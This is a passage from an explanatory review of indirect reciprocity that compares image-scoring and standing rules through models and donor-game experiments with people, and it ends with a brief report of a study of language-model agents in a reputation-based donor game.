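A simple case shows why the number of scores matters. If discriminators look at one past act, someone who helps half the time gives up half as much as someone who always helps and gets half the extra help. The help a player receives is then proportional to the help they give, which produces Brandt and Sigmund's tie. If discriminators look at two past acts and refuse only when both were refusals, the same person still gives up half as much but gets three quarters of the extra help. A player who occasionally refuses can therefore do better than both a defector and an unconditional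 helper. This allows discriminators to persist, since they refuse only now and then. The most damaging result against image scoring therefore does not apply to every version of it, and the graded scores of 1998 may have mattered more than they seemed to, judging by the two-score model.

### Adding learning or personal experience

Geng and colleagues (2026), whose learning agents had to refuse bad recipients under image scoring, also studied the leading eight. When reputations were almost always known, all eight were stable if γ > c/b, where γ is again the weight given to the next reward. In simulations, agents that began as defectors could learn each one. Under these rules, a good agent can refuse a bad recipient without losing its reputation, so learning from rewards does not discourage refusal.

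In *A model of local and global reciprocity*, Kawakatsu, Murase and colleagues (2026) kept image scoring but placed each player in a small neighbourhood. With some fixed probability, a player meets a neighbour and plays tit for tat, copying what that neighbour last did to anyone in the neighbourhood. Otherwise the player meets a stranger and helps if the stranger's public score is good. A player's acts towards both neighbours and strangers affect their score, and players make mistakes in helping and in judging.

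This combination can resist both unconditional helpers and defectors if neighbourhoods are small and the two kinds of meeting are suitably balanced. Kawakatsu and colleagues also asked what players should do when a neighbour's conduct and public score conflict. Cooperation was highest when players overlooked whichever was unfavourable, and forgiving bad conduct towards neighbours usually mattered more than forgiving a bad public score.

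Their test of stability is narrower than the search through 4,096 strategies. They check whether a rare newcomer in one neighbourhood earns less than the other players there. The model also includes the repeated meetings that Nowak and Sigmund had deliberately excluded, so it supports image scoring working alongside direct reciprocity, much as Alexander had imagined, rather than among strangers alone.

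## Do people help according to image scores?

Even if image scoring is unstable in the model, people may still use it. To test this, researchers have had people play the donor game for real money. They check whether donors favour recipients who have helped others, and how people treat someone who has refused to help a bad recipient.

### The laboratory game

Players start with some money and play several rounds of the donor game. Before deciding, donors usually see some record of what the recipient did as a donor in earlier rounds.

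Nowak and Sigmund describe the usual precautions in these experiments in their 2005 review. Players do not meet face to face, and neither other players nor experimenters can easily link a choice to a person. Players also know that the recipient will never be their donor later, so they cannot expect a direct return. Many give anyway, and they give more often when c is small compared with b or when they start with more money.

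### Do generous players receive more?

In *Cooperation through image scoring in humans*, Wedekind and Milinski (2000) tested eight groups of ten Swiss students. A gift cost the donor 2 francs and gave the recipient 4, so c/b was 0.5, five times as high as in the 1998 simulations. In each of six rounds, every player was a donor once and a recipient once. Players used pseudonyms, and donors saw all of the recipient's earlier choices.

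Milinski (2016) reports in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* that in seven of the eight groups, the recipients who got money had a higher average image score than those who got nothing. Players who seldom gave were the most selective and supported only recipients with very high scores.

Seinen and Schram (2006), in *Social status and group norms*, also found that many donors responded to the recipient's record. Donors' standards for how often a recipient should have helped others became similar within each group but differed between groups, as if each group had settled on its own threshold k.

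Seinen and Schram may not have ruled out direct reciprocity. In *Cooperation among strangers with limited information about reputation*, Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2005) pointed out that Seinen and Schram's players met the same people repeatedly, in random order, and believed the group was twice its real size. Some may have helped because they hoped to meet the recipient again. Bolton and colleagues therefore never paired the same two people twice in their own experiment, and told the players so.

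### Rewarding others or protecting one's own name

When all records are public, a donor who helps a generous recipient also improves their own record. The gift could be a reward, an investment in reputation, or both. Seinen and Schram compared their main groups with control groups that had no reputations, but this removes both motives at once. The 2005 review reports that players are much more likely to give when they know that others will learn of it.

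Engelmann and Fischbacher, in *Indirect reciprocity and strategic reputation building in an experimental helping game* (2009), separated the two motives by making only half of the players' records public at any time. Each player's record was public for either the first or the last 40 of 80 rounds, and showed their last five choices as donor. The experiment had five sessions in Zurich, each with 16 students. Helping cost 6 points and gave the recipient 15. The table gives the share of donors who helped, counting only recipients who had already made five choices.

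| | Recipient's record public | Recipient's record private |
|---|---|---|
| Donor's record public | 74% | 69% |
| Donor's record private | 37% | 32% |

Donors with private records could not gain a better reputation by helping, yet they helped 37 per cent of recipients with public records. In all five sessions, they tended to help recipients with better scores more often. This is good evidence that some people reward generosity even when they have nothing to gain. But these donors may have cared what the experimenters thought, or acted out of habits from ordinary life, where other people are often watching.

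Donors helped twice as often when their own records were public, so concern for one's own reputation also matters a great deal. They took less account of the recipient's score too, as one would expect if refusing anyone could damage their own score.

In an earlier version of the paper, Engelmann and Fischbacher (2004) sorted the 80 players by how they behaved. Twenty never helped while their records were private but helped several times while their records were public. Of these, 12 also did not clearly take the recipient's record into account. These 12, who made up 15 per cent of all players, behaved as Leimar and Hammerstein had predicted a payoff-maximising donor would.

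Players who helped at least twice as often when their record was public as when it was not earned more than players whose helping changed less. Players who ignored recipients' scores also earned more than those who responded to them, though this difference was not statistically significant. These earnings fit Leimar and Hammerstein's objection, but they do not show that selection would remove discriminators, because the experiment did not let successful strategies spread.

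The most profitable record was four acts of help out of five. At the rates of helping in the experiment, it earned a player an expected 2.42 points per round, compared with 1.92 for a perfect record and 1.39 for three out of five. A player could therefore refuse one recipient in five without earning less. This supports the argument that longer records allow occasional refusals, although a player who wanted only to maximise earnings had no reason to save those refusals for recipients with bad records.

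Dirk Semmann and colleagues tested concern for reputation in another way, which Milinski describes in his 2016 review. They combined the donor game with a public goods game, in which players pay into a common pot that the experimenters increase and divide equally among all players, whether or not they paid. Each player in the twenty groups of six had two pseudonyms in the public goods game, but used only one of them in the donor game. Players contributed much more to the pot under the pseudonym that could earn them help later.

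### Whether generosity pays

In the model, a good reputation must bring in at least as much as helpers give up to earn it. In Bolton and colleagues' experiment, it fell slightly short, so people who gave more often tended to earn less. Each additional gift left the giver about 9 cents worse off on average. If nobody had responded to gifts, it would have left them 50 cents worse off.

Nowak and Sigmund's review describes another experiment in which frequent givers often earned the highest payoffs. Their advantage appeared only after about a dozen rounds. Players in the model also need time to gain more from a good reputation than they gave up to earn it. Donors in the experiment could see the recipient's entire history, whereas Bolton and colleagues showed donors at most the recipient's last choice and its context.

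Refusing to help unhelpful people may also not be enough to sustain generosity. Ule, Schram and colleagues (2009), in *Indirect Punishment and Generosity Toward Strangers*, found that generosity paid off only when players could punish unhelpful strangers. This is another problem for the basic model, in which a donor can only help or refuse.

### Image scoring or standing?

Image scoring and standing both favour people who help, so we can't tell which rule donors use just from their preference for generous recipients. The rules differ when someone refuses to help a bad recipient, which damages the refuser's reputation under image scoring but not under standing.

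Milinski, Semmann and colleagues (2001), in *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, built an experiment around this difference. They tested 23 groups of seven over 16 rounds. In each group, they had secretly told one player to refuse every time. This player is Ben in the earlier example. Under either rule, Ann should refuse to help Ben. The experiment tests whether Dan helps Ann when he later meets her.

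Donors refused people in Ann's position almost as often as image scoring predicted, and much more often than standing predicted. In 12 groups, the experimenters displayed the recipient's past choices and information about the people the recipient had chosen to help or refuse. In the other 11, they displayed only the choices. The extra information made no obvious difference, probably because all the players had watched every earlier meeting.

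Players who had refused the constant refuser then gave more often to others. Nowak and Sigmund took this to mean that these players expected the refusal to hurt their reputation and did not rely on others to understand their reasons. That is plausible, but players who wanted to give a certain amount over the whole game would behave the same way.

Milinski and colleagues suggested that the standing strategy might demand too much working memory. According to the 2005 review, players generally took longer to decide when they could see a full history of the game, which suggests that they tried to consider the recipient's past recipients. But their choices looked much like those of players who saw only the recipient's score.

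In his 2016 review, Milinski adds that someone with a score of +15 still has a good score if an observer has missed a few acts, whereas one missed act can prevent an observer from telling whether a refusal was justified, as standing requires. He proposes that standing may have failed so often in the past that people came to prefer scoring. The experiment cannot confirm this history, because the students' behavior over 16 rounds could reflect an inherited tendency, a learned habit or a rule of thumb adopted on the spot.

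### Three levels of information

Bolton and colleagues varied what donors knew about recipients. They paid 192 students at Penn State University to play 14 rounds. Some donors saw nothing about the recipient, others saw the recipient's last choice as donor, and the rest saw both that choice and the last choice of the person it had affected. Giving brought the recipient $1.25 and cost the donor $0.25 in half of the sessions and $0.75 in the others.

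With no information, q is zero, so the condition q > c/b predicts that helping will not last. Yet donors gave in 75 per cent of meetings at the low cost and 19 per cent at the high cost. Reputation cannot account for these gifts, but players may have cared about fairness or passed on the generosity they had received. Across the whole experiment, they gave 71 per cent of the time if they had received a gift in their last turn as recipient, and 33 per cent if they had not.

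Seeing the recipient's last choice increased giving at the high cost but not at the low cost. Donors gave the most at both costs when they also saw the context of that choice. The table shows how often donors with both pieces of information gave to each kind of recipient.

| What the recipient last did | Cost $0.25 | Cost $0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Helped someone who had helped | 91% | 66% |
| Helped someone who had refused | 80% | 49% |
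| Refused someone who had refused | 75% | 32% |
| Refused someone who had helped | 50% | 29% |

If donors had followed image scoring strictly, the first two rows would match, as would the last two. If they had followed standing, the third row would be nearly as high as the first. At the high cost, the results are closer to image scoring, since a justified refusal earned only 3 percentage points more help than an unjustified one. The gap was 25 points at the low cost, but neither difference was statistically significant.

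Bolton and colleagues concluded that people give more when they can justify their choices, but the figures only partly support this. The fuller information raised cooperation mainly because donors gave more often to recipients who had helped. They gave to them 90 per cent of the time instead of 69 when the cost of giving was low, and 60 per cent instead of 43 when it was high. Donors treated recipients who had refused almost exactly as they did with less information.

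### Who looks further back?

In later experiments, donors could choose whether to look at the context. In *Reputation-based cooperation* (Swakman, Molleman and colleagues, 2016), 160 people played 100 rounds in groups of ten. Helping cost the donor 200 points and gave the recipient 250, so c/b was 0.8. Donors always saw the recipient's last three choices. In 12 of the 16 groups, they could also pick one of these choices and see the record the recipient had seen when making it. This was free in six groups and cost 5 points in the other six.

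Donors asked for this record in about a third of their decisions. They asked mainly about refusals, which accounted for 62.5 per cent of requests when asking was free and 87.5 per cent when it cost something. They asked most often when the recipient had a mixed record. Donors usually helped a recipient who had refused a selfish player, but helped much less often if the recipient had refused a generous one.

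This is clearer support for standing than either of the earlier experiments found, but it applies to only some of the players. The most common strategy was to consider only the recipient's own choices. People who followed it helped 4 per cent of recipients with three refusals and 81 per cent of those with three acts of help. A substantial minority also considered the context, nearly all of them by excusing justified refusals. Groups with access to the extra information helped somewhat more than those without it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

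In *Experimental evidence of selective inattention in reputation-based cooperation* (Okada, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2018), 152 people could choose up to four of ten pieces of information about a recipient. Five described the recipient's past choices, and five gave context about the people those choices had affected. When donors first saw that the recipient had helped, the context had no significant effect on their decision. When they first saw refusals, they helped more if the people refused had seldom helped others. This agrees with Swakman and colleagues' finding that context matters mainly after a refusal.

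Okada and colleagues also found that when donors first looked at the recipient's own past recipients and saw that they were bad, how the recipient had treated those people had no significant effect on the donors' decisions. They interpret this as "selective inattention", which would suit a rule that leaves people's reputations unchanged after they meet a bad player. But the finding rests on 254 decisions, and a nonsignificant result in a sample of that size is weak evidence that people ignore the information.

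Other researchers have asked people directly for their judgements. In the first of three experiments in *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* (2020), 200 people in Japan rated someone who helped or refused to help a person with a good or bad reputation. The researchers concluded that people regard refusing to help someone with a bad reputation as neither justified nor unjustified, a judgement between those of image scoring and standing.

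### Groups, markets and artificial players

Reputation can also support cooperation in groups if people can respond to individuals. Milinski's review describes an experiment in which groups of six alternated between the public goods game and the donor game. Contributions stayed high while players could refuse help to those who had not contributed, but collapsed after round 16, once players learned there would be no more donor games.

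Scores alone did not sustain cooperation in group games. Duca and Nax (2018), in *Groups and scores*, tested several scoring rules, and cooperation declined under all of them. A donor can refuse one person with a bad score, but withholding a contribution from a group also hurts its generous members.

Markets provide evidence from outside the laboratory. Nowak and Sigmund describe eBay's rating system, in which users raised or lowered each other's public score by one point after a sale. Bolton and colleagues take the site's large volume of trade as a sign that such rough information can work. They also cite the economist Avner Greif's account of the Maghribi traders, eleventh-century Mediterranean merchants who shared news of dishonest agents by letter. The traders refused to employ an agent who had cheated one of them, but did not blame anyone for cheating such an agent in return. Their rule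 resembles standing, while eBay's score is closer to image scoring. Neither case is a controlled test, because people trade for profit as well as for reputation.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents based on language models in a donor game where they never met the same partner twice. The agents cooperated more when recipients could tell the whole group how donors had behaved. Reasoning models helped when they stood to gain more from a good reputation than they gave up, and refused otherwise, whereas some chat models helped even when they stood to lose. Because the researchers had told the agents to pursue their own interests, the experiment tests whether reputation makes helping worthwhile, but not whether a tendency to discriminate could evolve.
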